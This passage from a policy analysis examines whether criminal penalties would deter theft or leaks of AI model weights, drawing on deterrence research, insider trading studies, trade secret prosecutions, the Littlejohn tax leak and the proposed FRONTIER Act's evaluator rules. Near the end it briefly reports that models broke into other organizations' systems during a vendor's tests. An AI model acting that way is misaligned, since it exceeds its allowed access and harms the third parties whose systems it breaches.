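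The policing results are harder to apply. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Police on the street do not watch what people do on a company's servers. The nearest equivalent for model weights is monitoring that employees know about. A developer can concentrate it on the few servers that hold the weights, much as police concentrate patrols on the worst street corners. This is only an analogy, and the 6% to 13% drop in calls does not show how many thefts such monitoring would prevent.

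Companies may respond differently from individuals. *What Works*, a review by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, was the only single measure that did, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. This suggests that a larger fine would better deter a company from buying stolen weights if it were combined with inspections or some other way of discovering the purchase.

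### What insider trading shows

Like people who steal trade secrets, insider traders often have lawful access to the information, break a duty by using it, and can make a lot of money quickly. But a trade leaves a public record in the market, while a copied file may leave evidence only in the developer's logs.

Passing a law may achieve little by itself. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied the 103 countries with stock markets. Eighty-seven had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost of raising money from shareholders did not change after a country passed a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. This cost reflects investors' confidence rather than how much insider trading took place. Countries that start prosecuting may also be improving their markets in other ways that lower this cost, though the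 study controlled for several.

*Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, comes closer to measuring behavior. It uses more than 6,500 trades from 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study two changes in legal risk. The first came in 2014, when an appeals court made it harder to convict people who traded on second-hand tips. Their trading volume then rose by about 31% of a standard deviation. The second was the appointment of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York known for pursuing insider traders. During his tenure, insiders in his district traded less aggressively and acted only on more valuable tips.

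Both changes affected the chance of a successful prosecution more than they affected the maximum sentence, so the results fit the broader research. The main weakness is that the data include only people the SEC investigated, so they omit anyone who gave up insider trading entirely. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound, which seems plausible, but other things may also have changed in New York's markets while Bharara was in office.

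Findings conflict on whether harsher penalties deter crime. Kosdrosky (2015), in *Penalties don't work with insider trading*, describes research by Cindy Schipani and Nejat Seyhun of the University of Michigan. Congress raised the penalties repeatedly, yet the number of suspiciously profitable trades by company insiders rose from 60,000 in 1975–84 to more than 200,000 in 2005–14. That comparison is weak evidence on its own because trading in general may have grown too. Schipani and Seyhun think higher penalties failed because the law is vague about what counts as insider information.

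This explanation matters for AI because trade secret law is much clearer about copying weights than about distillation. An engineer who copies weights for a rival can hardly think it is legal, but a company that distills a model through ordinary customer accounts can plausibly argue that it has broken no law. Longer prison sentences would probably do little to deter distillation until courts or Congress decide whether it is theft.

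Hui and Zheng, however, found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents imposed heavier penalties for insider trading, and that company insiders made fewer opportunistic sales in parts of the country with more such judges. Harsher penalties may therefore deter professionals more than they deter teenagers. But these places differ in other ways, and the SEC considers judges' ideology when making litigation choices, so insiders there may also face a different chance of being sued.

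Civil suits seem to deter too. Some states have made it harder by law for shareholders to sue directors and officers on a company's behalf. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading* (Adhikari, Agrawal and Sharma, 2025) compares companies before and after these laws, which states passed at different times. Insiders' trades, especially their sales of shares, became more profitable once the risk of a suit fell. This is encouraging for the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, although directors usually have more money to lose than an engineer does.

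Even so, most insider traders are probably never prosecuted. Patel and Putniņš estimate in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets* (2021) that there is at least four times as much illegal insider trading as is prosecuted. They put the chance of detection or prosecution at about 15%, according to InvestorDaily. They also found that insider trading is more likely when more people have the information, which is another reason for a developer to limit access to its weights.

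These figures suggest that fines are only part of the deterrent. The median insider trader in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample made about $95,000, and the median financial penalty was $160,000. With a 15% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $24,000, or about a quarter of the gain. If insiders are cautious, the threat of prison and of losing their careers must account for much of their caution, unless they greatly overestimate the chance of getting caught. But research on crime in general suggests that would-be offenders mostly underestimate that chance, according to *How to Punish a Corporation*.

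### Prosecutions and sentences for stealing trade secrets

Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act are rare. The lawyer Andrew Kim's 2018 article *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* covers 136 cases against 187 people charged between 1997 and 2015, which implies an average of at least seven cases a year nationwide. About nine-tenths of defendants with Western names and four-fifths of those of Asian heritage were convicted of something serious. Average prison sentences were just under a year for the first group and about two years for the second.

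A thief can be unlikely to be punished even when the conviction rate is high, because prosecutors choose cases they expect to win and victims may prefer a quiet settlement to a public trial. Researchers can't estimate the chance of punishment without knowing how many thefts occur, and nobody has a reliable count. A rise in prosecutions could mean more theft, better detection or a change in the Justice Department's priorities.

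Comparing places before and after a change in the law can help show whether it deters theft, but only if the study measures theft. The economist Ivan Png studied US states that adopted a uniform trade secrets law at different times. Large companies and those in high-technology industries tended to spend more on research afterward. They may have felt better protected, but higher spending is not evidence that fewer employees stole from them. No study seems to have measured theft before and after Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act or raised its fines.

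Individual cases show how far sentences can differ.

| Defendant | What was involved | Sentence | Facts that help to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Jet engine designs from GE Aviation | 20 years | Chinese intelligence officer, convicted at trial though the plan failed; released early in a prisoner exchange |
| Walter Liew | DuPont's process for a white pigment | 15 years | Supplied it to Chinese state-owned companies under contracts worth about $28 million |
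| Sergey Aleynikov | Goldman Sachs's trading code | 97 months | Took it to a competitor; an appeals court reversed the convictions |
| Chenguang Gong | Technology with military uses | 46 months | Pleaded guilty; intended loss above $3.5 million |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car program | 18 months | Pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts; later pardoned |
| Linwei Ding | Documents on Google's AI supercomputers | One year less a day | Convicted only of theft; never used the documents to build a product |
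| Israeli citizen working in Arizona | Semiconductor design data | Time served | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy |

The two longest sentences were in cases involving the Chinese state, and Liew's customers used what he sold them. The defendants who pleaded guilty received much shorter sentences. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so their average sentence would mean little. Based on Kim's figures, Ding's sentence appears more typical than Liew's.

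The statutory maximum had little effect on most of these sentences. Ding's seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years each (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He faced up to 70 years in total on those counts and received less than one year. Doubling the maximum to 140 years would almost certainly not have changed his sentence.

Levandowski's case is probably the closest to an engineer taking secrets to a rival AI company. He left Google's self-driving car program and was soon working for Uber. Google's sister company Waymo then sued Uber. Judge William Alsup, who oversaw that suit, recommended a criminal investigation almost a year before it settled, according to Fortune (2020). A civil suit can thus raise the chance of prosecution as well as cost the thief money. Levandowski was bankrupt by the time Alsup sentenced him.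 The sentence was 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

But he never went to prison. Alsup let him delay serving his sentence until the COVID-19 pandemic had eased, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Another engineer could reasonably conclude that even a conviction does not always lead to prison, though few would want to go through the same experience.

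Ordinary defendants can also avoid further time in prison. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that the defendant in the Arizona case was sentenced to time served, meaning the time already spent in custody was enough. Someone given such a sentence has still been arrested and jailed, even if the sentence looks lenient from outside.

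### Doubling the maximum or the chance of detection

The expected-penalty formula shows why raising the maximum sentence may do so little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 15% chance of being caught and charged (the estimate for insider trading), that 80% of those charged are convicted, and that their average sentence is 24 months. The expected penalty is then 0.15 × 0.8 × 24, or about 2.9 months in prison.

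If Congress doubled the maximum sentence from ten years to 20, most sentences would stay the same because they were well below the old maximum. If one convicted thief in 20 received the maximum both before and after the change, the average sentence would rise from 24 months to 30. If the chance of detection doubled instead, and prosecutors charged the same share of those detected, the chance of a charge would double to 30%.

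An arrest can also end a career. The last column assumes that this happens to everyone charged, convicted or not, and that an engineer dreads it as much as three years in prison.

| Change | Chance of a charge | Average sentence if convicted | Expected prison time | With the loss of a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 24 months | 2.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Maximum sentence doubles | 15% | 30 months | 3.6 months | 9.0 months |
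| Every sentence doubles | 15% | 48 months | 5.8 months | 11.2 months |
| Chance of detection doubles | 30% | 24 months | 5.8 months | 16.6 months |

Doubling the maximum sentence raises the total by less than a tenth, while doubling the chance of detection doubles it. Raising the maximum would not make judges double every sentence, and even if they did, the total would rise by only about a third. In this example, the fourth year in prison is also as frightening as the first. If people care less about years in the distant future, longer sentences add even less.

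The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If most weight thieves would receive the ten-year maximum, doubling that maximum would matter much more. That could happen if judges used development cost as the loss, since the guidelines recommend about ten years for a loss above $90 million. For a thief with no career to lose, doubling every sentence would deter as much as doubling the chance of detection.

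The cost of each approach also matters. Durlauf and Nagin use a formal model of crime policy to compare combinations of certainty and severity of punishment that give the same expected sentence, counting the cost of catching offenders separately from the cost of imprisoning them. For weight theft, the developer bears much of the cost of detection and has its own reasons to pay it.

### The costs of enforcement

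More prosecutions do not help if the government charges the wrong people. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing the design of an American device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China. They dropped the case that September, after other scientists explained that the designs he had sent were of something else.

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. But many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was charged in 2020 with wire fraud and false statements for allegedly hiding his work with a Beijing university while receiving NASA funding. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September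 2021. By then he had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, though the university later reinstated him.

Kim's study suggests that such mistakes disproportionately affect defendants of Asian heritage. They were about twice as likely as defendants with Western names to avoid conviction for any serious crime, and received sentences about twice as long when convicted. This is consistent with prosecutors bringing weaker cases against them. It does not prove bias, because an acquitted person may be guilty, and cases linked to a foreign government may deserve longer sentences. Kim also had to infer heritage from names, and his sample was fairly small.

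The fear of a mistaken prosecution can drive away researchers who have done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving will stay. The pandemic and hostility toward Asian Americans probably contributed to their fear. Still, the percentages are large, and American AI companies recruit from the same universities.

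The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said his review had not found that bias drove the prosecutions, and attributed them to genuine security concerns. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department said it would keep prosecuting espionage and theft, and would consider civil or administrative remedies for some researchers who failed to disclose foreign ties.

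Wrongful prosecutions also weaken deterrence. A penalty deters theft only to the extent that stealing raises the risk of being punished. If engineers of Chinese descent believe they may be charged whether or not they steal, the threat of prosecution gives them less reason to avoid theft. Wrongful prosecution should be less likely in cases over copied weights than in cases over know-how, because an employee is unlikely to take home several terabytes of data by accident.

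## How do other laws punish outsiders who betray secrets they were trusted with?

Four federal laws punish people who disclose secrets that the government trusted them with, even if they did not intend anyone to profit. Two carry up to five years in prison, and the other two carry up to one year. Only the law on tax data has a well-documented enforcement record, and that record is not very encouraging about deterrence. Most of its known cases before 2024 ended in probation, and the contractor Charles Littlejohn leaked thousands of tax returns even though he expected the leak to ruin his life.

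### Who the laws cover and what they punish

The table uses the statutory texts in TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, TRAC's *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, FindLaw's *Confidential information protection* and PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §2613*.

| Law | Who it covers | What it protects | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905 | Federal employees and a few others, such as company staff on a formal exchange with an agency | Trade secrets and other business or financial information that reaches them through their work | Knowing that the information is confidential | 1 year, a fine and loss of the job |
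| Statistical data law, 44 U.S.C. § 3572 | Agency staff and sworn agents, including outside researchers | Information that an agency collects for statistics under a promise of confidentiality | Knowing that the disclosure is prohibited, and making it willfully | 5 years and $250,000 |
| Tax data law, 26 U.S.C. § 7213 | Current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' staff | Tax returns and related information | Making the disclosure willfully | 5 years and $5,000; federal employees also lose their jobs |
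| Toxic Substances Control Act, 15 U.S.C. § 2613 | People with access to the data under the Act, including contractors | Confidential business data about chemicals | Knowing that the information is protected, and disclosing it willfully | 1 year and a fine |

The Trade Secrets Act, which is much older than the Defend Trade Secrets Act, does not cover most contractors and outside experts. A consultant who advises an agency could face no charge under the older act for disclosing a document that a civil servant could be charged for disclosing.

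The statistical data law covers people whose position is closest to that of an outside AI evaluator. Agencies sometimes let researchers work with confidential records, and the law treats these researchers as "agents" of the agency. The definition, in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, includes employees of private organizations and university-affiliated researchers. Once agents have sworn to observe the law's limits, they face the same penalty as the agency's own staff.

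Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, chemical companies give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data that they keep from competitors. The EPA can share this data with contractors and subcontractors under rules that CustomsMobile reproduces.

None of the four laws requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant intended an economic benefit, as § 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act does, or intended to help a foreign government, as § 1831 can. Someone who leaks on principle therefore cannot use the fact that nobody was paid as a defense. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, because each law protects a broader category.

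These laws are also narrower than the Economic Espionage Act because they punish disclosure rather than copying. A researcher who took statistical records home and showed them to nobody would not have committed the crime in § 3572. In 1997, Congress made it a separate crime to look at tax returns without permission.

The penalties also help reassure the people who supply the data. According to GovInfo's *Confidential information protection*, Congress found when it passed the current statistical data law that declining public trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete. A penalty that reassures people could be useful even if it deterred very few leaks.

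### How often prosecutors use them

Leaking tax data was once a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. In 1976 Congress made it a felony, raised the maximum to five years and extended the penalty to contractors.

Prosecutors have rarely used § 7213. *Defendant Charles Littlejohn's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2024) identifies only nine other cases charged under it, going back to about 1990. Seven ended in probation. One defendant had accessed the tax accounts of a woman, her sister and her mother to trade the information for sex, and received three months of probation. Another had sold information on at least 24 people for about $1,500, for use in fraud, and received three years of probation. The two who went to prison had also stolen someone's identity. The count comes from lawyers who wanted a short sentence for their client, so it may be incomplete.

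Violations are far more common than prosecutions. *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, shows that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) completed 1,694 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2021 into whether employees had willfully looked at tax data without permission. It found violations in about 460 (27%) of them. The IRS also confirmed about 49 (24%) of 204 cases of unauthorized disclosure, according to FedScoop.

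Only four of the nine cases that Littlejohn's lawyers found date from those years, which suggests that fewer than one in ten of the 49 confirmed disclosures led to a charge under § 7213. The comparison is rough, because some of the disclosures may have been careless rather than willful, and prosecutors may have charged others under different laws.

The more common punishment is losing the job. FedScoop reports that 82% of the IRS employees who looked at data without permission were suspended, were removed or resigned. The IRS removed all those who also disclosed the data.

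Much less is known about the other three laws. Prosecutors have won at least one conviction under the Trade Secrets Act, against a customs official. An appeals court upheld it in *United States v. Wallington* (1989), and ruled that the government must prove the defendant knew the information was confidential. It is unclear whether anyone has faced charges under the statistical data law or the disclosure provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* has headings for crimes such as reporting violations and refusing entry to inspectors, but none for wrongful disclosure. This is only weak evidence that the disclosure provision goes unused, because the list seems to be meant for chemical companies rather than EPA contractors.

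### The contractor who leaked tax returns

Littlejohn worked on IRS contracts for a consulting firm, on and off, between 2008 and 2013. He received regular training on the criminal penalties for disclosing tax data. According to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), he applied to the firm again in 2017, hoping to get access to President Trump's tax returns, which Trump had declined to release. The firm rehired him and gave him access to taxpayer data in February 2018.

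A search for the president's name might have raised an alarm, so he used broader search terms that would return Trump's records along with others. The IRS also had controls to detect large uploads and downloads, but he found a gap in them and uploaded the records to a private website in November 2018. He kept copies on several devices, including an iPod. Between August and October 2019 he gave the records to the *New York Times*, which began publishing articles about them in September 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election.

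By then he had stolen a second set of records, covering about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and 600 entities. He gave them to the news organization ProPublica, which used them in about 50 articles. As written, § 7213 also forbids recipients of leaked returns from publishing them, but prosecutors did not charge either news organization.

Littlejohn last gave reporters Trump's tax records in spring 2020, but investigators did not learn that he was responsible until more than three years later. He pleaded guilty to one count in October 2023, and Judge Ana Reyes sentenced him to the maximum of five years in January 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the sentence on July 17, 2026 (FindLaw, *United States of America, Appellee v. Charles Edward Littlejohn, Appellant*).

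This was far more than the sentencing guidelines recommended. His range started at 4 to 10 months, and Reyes raised it to 12 to 18 months because he had disclosed so many people's data. Prosecutors pointed out that the initial range would have been the same if he had leaked only one return. This is a failure of what Stigler called marginal deterrence. After taking Trump's records, Littlejohn had little legal reason not to take thousands of other people's. Prosecutors could have created such a reason by charging the leaks separately, and Reyes said she was "perplexed" that they had not.

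### Can a penalty deter someone who acts on principle?

Reyes said the sentence had to "deter others who might feel an obligation to break the law", according to Straight Arrow News' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump's tax returns sentenced to 5 years*. Prosecutors had argued that people in Littlejohn's position may weigh a few months in prison against the good they expect from a leak, and that perhaps he had too.

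Two cases gave some reason to think sentences for leaks were too light. In January 2020, an IRS analyst received probation for leaking confidential bank reports about Trump's former lawyer. In 2021, a Treasury official who had given a reporter more than 50,000 documents received six months in prison.

But Littlejohn does not seem to have expected a light sentence. In 2020 he wrote that giving the second set of records to the media "would almost certainly mean signing my life away to misery", according to his lawyers' memorandum. That August, a family friend in her twenties died of cancer. He wrote in his journal that people should live as if they will die tomorrow, and he contacted ProPublica the following week. A person in that frame of mind may not give much weight to the prospect of prison some years later.

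Another leaker's recent long prison sentence did not stop Littlejohn either. In August 2018, a court sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to 63 months in prison for mailing one classified report to a news organization. Littlejohn uploaded Trump's tax records about three months later. But Winner had broken a different law, and there is no evidence that he had her case in mind.

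The quotations are not neutral evidence, because his lawyers chose them to show that he was sincere. He also tried hard not to get caught. He stole the second set of records using virtual machines (simulated computers) and destroyed one of them within minutes of taking the data. Before returning his work laptop, he deleted nearly all the files in his profile. The threat of punishment probably made him more careful, but it did not stop him.

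The timing of detection matters more for a leaker like Littlejohn than for a thief who wants money. An engineer who takes secrets to a rival can still lose the new job and the money if arrested later. Littlejohn wanted the public to read about the tax returns, so the IRS could have defeated his purpose only by stopping the leak before publication.

The IRS has since closed some of the routes by which data could leave. It now blocks more than 1,000 email websites, though significant weaknesses remain, according to the *Annual Assessment of the IRS's Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2024* by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). A House bill introduced in May 2024 proposed raising the maximum penalty to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to a separate TIGTA evaluation. A block on uploads to private websites would have been much more likely to stop Littlejohn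 than the threat of another five years in prison.

People who considered a leak and decided against it never appear in court, so Littlejohn's case does not prove that threats fail with principled people in general. The law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah argues in Tax Notes (2024) that IRS workers almost never leak because they expect to be caught, lose their jobs and probably go to jail. He thinks ten months in prison would be enough to deter them. He seems too optimistic about detection, given that Littlejohn went unidentified for so long. But he may be right that most employees value their own freedom above the public's right to know, and a penalty can be worth having if it deters all but a rare few.

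DCReport's *A Federal Judge Biden Appointed Declares Pro-Trump Bias, Ignores History* (2024) describes two earlier exceptions, both leaks with motives similar to Littlejohn's. The first exposed President Nixon's taxes. The second came decades later from Remy Welling, an IRS auditor whose superiors had ordered her to close an audit of a chip maker without conducting it. Between the two leaks, Congress had raised the maximum sentence from one year to five. The increase did not end principled leaks, but it may have made them rarer.

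### What a lack of prosecutions can mean

If nobody has ever faced charges under the statistical data law, one plausible explanation is that the threat of prosecution deters people. Academic researchers depend on access to data for their careers and would usually gain little by revealing someone's survey answers.

Another possible explanation is that violations go undetected. Three years passed between the first *New York Times* articles and the charge against Littlejohn, so a count of prosecutions during that time would not have included a leak that prosecutors later called unparalleled in the IRS's history. Routine snooping can also be hard to detect. GAO found that, as of December 2022, the IRS had left seven tax processing systems out of the inventory it uses to monitor unauthorized access.

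An agency may also know about violations and fire the people responsible, as the IRS usually does. Or it may have too few people with access for anyone to expect a prosecution. Suppose an agency has 500 sworn researchers and that, without any threat of punishment, each would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a given year. There would be about five leaks in ten years. If each leak had a 15% chance of leading to a prosecution (the estimate for insider trading), the expected number of prosecutions would be 0.75, and the chance of none would be about 47%.

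If the threat of prison prevented half of those leaks, the chance of seeing no prosecutions would rise to about 69%, which is only about one and a half times the chance if the threat had no effect. The absence of prosecutions would therefore be weak evidence that the penalty deters leaks.

Random audits would be more informative. An agency could pick a random sample of researchers and check whether their work explained every record they had opened. Unlike investigations that start from a complaint, these audits would give an estimate of how many violations normally go unnoticed. They would also help to show whether a rise in cases reflects more snooping or better detection. Either could explain why IRS cases of unauthorized access rose from 115 in 2020 to 125 in roughly the first seven months of 2023, as the Washington Times (2024) reports.

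Agencies could also plant false records and watch for them to appear elsewhere. This would help most with secret sales, since the buyer has a strong reason to keep quiet. Leaks to the press are easier to notice because the leaker wants publicity, even if the source stays unknown for years. A lack of news stories is therefore fairly good evidence that few people are leaking on principle, but almost no evidence about sales.

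Publishing how many violations an agency confirmed, and how many of those went to prosecutors, would show whether the agency was missing violations or choosing not to pursue them in court.

Even a low violation rate would not prove that the criminal penalty caused it. The researchers might behave well because the agency vets them, because they would lose access to the data if they leaked it, or because they have no wish to leak. To isolate the penalty's effect, someone would have to compare people who had the same access and monitoring but faced different punishments. An agency about to extend criminal penalties to its outside researchers could do this by first applying them to a randomly chosen half and auditing both halves for a few years.

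## Would penalties for accredited evaluators add deterrence?

A new criminal penalty would probably do little to stop an evaluator from selling a developer's weights, because the sale is already a serious crime and a new penalty would not make it easier to detect. The penalty could matter more for evaluators who expose weights through recklessness or publish them on principle, whom criminal law mostly does not cover today. But a law broad enough to cover both groups could also deter evaluators from reporting that a model is dangerous.

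### The evaluators that new laws would create

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license evaluators called independent verification organizations, or IVOs (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Each of the largest developers would have to hire an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months.

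A developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and whatever else the assessment reasonably requires. The bill does not specify whether that includes the weights. An IVO could review a developer's policies without them, but it might need them for tests of the model's internals.

The bill lets developers impose "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" on IVOs, as long as these are narrowly tailored to protect secrets. Subcontractors must follow the same terms. This mostly solves the *Monsanto* problem of disclosure without a duty of secrecy, but only if the developer imposes the terms, because the bill does not directly impose such a duty itself.

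No provision of the bill fines or imprisons an IVO for a leak. The fines for breaking the verification rules, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, mentions no penalty for leaks either. Willfully violating an emergency order that restricts a dangerous model is punishable by ten years in prison under the bill, so the drafters were not against criminal penalties in general.

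An IVO that leaked confidential information could lose its license, because the bill requires Commerce to revoke the license of an IVO that fails to meet its obligations, and those appear to include confidentiality. Read literally, the bill would require revocation for a mislaid notebook as well as for stolen weights. Under Stigler's principle of marginal deterrence, penalties should instead rise with the seriousness of the offense. Commerce could set graduated penalties, because the bill directs it to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action and when it loses its license.

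Another provision could weaken deterrence. The bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over losses related to a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Suppose an IVO carelessly exposed a model's weights and terrorists used them in an attack that killed 100 people. The IVO could argue that the victims' families cannot sue it, because carelessness is not willful misconduct. The immunity seems meant for evaluators who honestly misjudge a risk, so a court might refuse to extend it to leaks, but the wording is broad. The developer could probably still sue over the lost value of its weights.

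Illinois has enacted an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect in 2028. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires such audits, according to the law firm Cooley. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that, while the bill was in committee, the state Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Later amendments required auditors to have competence and technical expertise, but not a license.

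The FRONTIER Act has a second kind of evaluator, an unlicensed auditor who checks each year whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The table compares all three.

| | FRONTIER: licensed IVO | FRONTIER: annual auditor | Illinois: annual auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers must hire one | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
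| Secrecy | Terms the developer sets, if narrowly tailored | Terms the developer sets, which may ban copying and require review on its premises | The same as for FRONTIER's annual auditor |
| Penalty for an evaluator that leaks | Loss of license | None | None |
| Must the developer report a theft of weights to the government? | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours | Only if it results in death or injury |

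The FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois audit requirement if Congress passed it. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 315 among the state laws the bill targets. But passage looks uncertain. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a House member was pushing for a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

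Outside auditors will start work before either law could apply. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, under an accord with the White House. No new statutory penalty will cover these auditors, so a leak would fall under their contracts and existing laws.

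### Four cases under existing law

Suppose an American evaluator has an account that can open a developer's weights and has signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids copying them except for testing. The table shows what could happen in four invented cases.

| What the evaluator does | Is it a crime today? | Can the developer sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells copied weights to a rival | Yes, with up to ten years in prison | Yes, for trade secret misappropriation and breach of contract |
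| Gives the weights to a foreign lab | Almost always, with up to 10 or 15 years | Yes, on the same grounds |
| Leaves the weights on an unsecured server | Probably not | Yes for breach of contract; a trade secret claim is disputable |
| Publishes confidential findings because the model seems dangerous | Probably not | Probably for breach of contract; a trade secret claim is disputable |

The sale is theft of trade secrets under § 1832. The evaluator had no permission to copy the file for this purpose, intended the rival to benefit, and could hardly deny knowing that the sale would harm the developer. Prosecutors might add a wire fraud charge if they can show that the evaluator only pretended to honor the agreement. After *Van Buren*, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably not apply, because the evaluator's account already had access to the file.

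In the second case, lawyers would mostly argue about which crime the evaluator committed. If a foreign government controls the lab and the evaluator knows it, the gift is economic espionage even if nobody gains financially. If the lab is an ordinary private company, prosecutors can use § 1832 by proving that the evaluator meant to help its business. Both charges might fail if the evaluator gave the weights to academics abroad out of a belief in open science and didn't know of any benefit to a government. This case resembles that of someone who posts the weights online on principle.

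The clearest gap in criminal law concerns evaluators who leave the weights on an unsecured server. Both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act require the defendant to act knowingly, and an evaluator who forgot to set a password did not knowingly send the weights to anyone. An evaluator who ignored two warnings from a colleague that the server was open would probably not be guilty either, because ignoring a warning is recklessness rather than intent. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but a small evaluation firm could not pay for the loss of a frontier model. To win a trade secret claim as well, the developer would have to persuade a court that exposing a file counts as disclosing it.

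The FRONTIER Act could make this kind of accident slightly more likely because it would require IVOs to keep unredacted assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. These records would presumably not include the weights, but they could include detailed descriptions of a model's weaknesses and of the developer's security. The Illinois law requires only the developer to keep the unredacted audit report.

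The fourth case, in which an evaluator publishes test results to warn the public, is the most disputed. Section 1832 probably does not apply, because the evaluator does not intend anyone to profit. The developer could claim that the results are a trade secret because rivals could use them. That argument is fairly good for a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, but weaker for the bare finding that the model helps with weapons, which is valuable to keep secret mainly because it is embarrassing. The contract claim is more straightforward, although a court might refuse to enforce a promise that hides a serious danger from the public. The immunity in § 1833(b) would not protect the evaluator, because it covers confidential reports to officials or lawyers, not publication.

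An IVO would have better options than publishing. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would send its full assessment reports to Commerce and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk there within 72 hours. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment report, and Commerce could review redactions it thought too broad. But these channels are for the organization. If an IVO's managers softened a report, a dissenting employee could use the bill's confidential system for reporting some kinds of safety incident, but the bill contains no protection for that employee against dismissal or a lawsuit.

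Auditors in Illinois would have even less certainty. SB 315 bars developers from using contracts to silence a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not specify who the employer must be. An auditor's staff could argue that the definition covers them. However, the section also requires developers to post notices of these rights in their own workplaces, which suggests that the legislature had only the developers' staff in mind.

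### Have evaluators leaked anything?

There appears to be no public report of a professional AI evaluator leaking a model's weights. The closest cases are the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, by someone with authorized access, and the Claude Mythos Preview incident, in which people linked to a contractor reportedly used the model but did not copy it.

Evaluators have had near misses, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a lot of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information. The May incident resembles the unsecured server in the third case.

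Evaluators can also fail without leaking anything. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during its tests. Irregular attributed all the breaches to a single issue. No weights leaked, but the episode shows that one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers at once. If an evaluator kept several developers' weights on one unsecured server, that server could expose all of them.

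This record is weak evidence of how well existing law deters evaluators. Probably few of them have ever held frontier weights, so there might have been no leaks even without any law, and a secret sale might never be discovered.

### What a new offense could add

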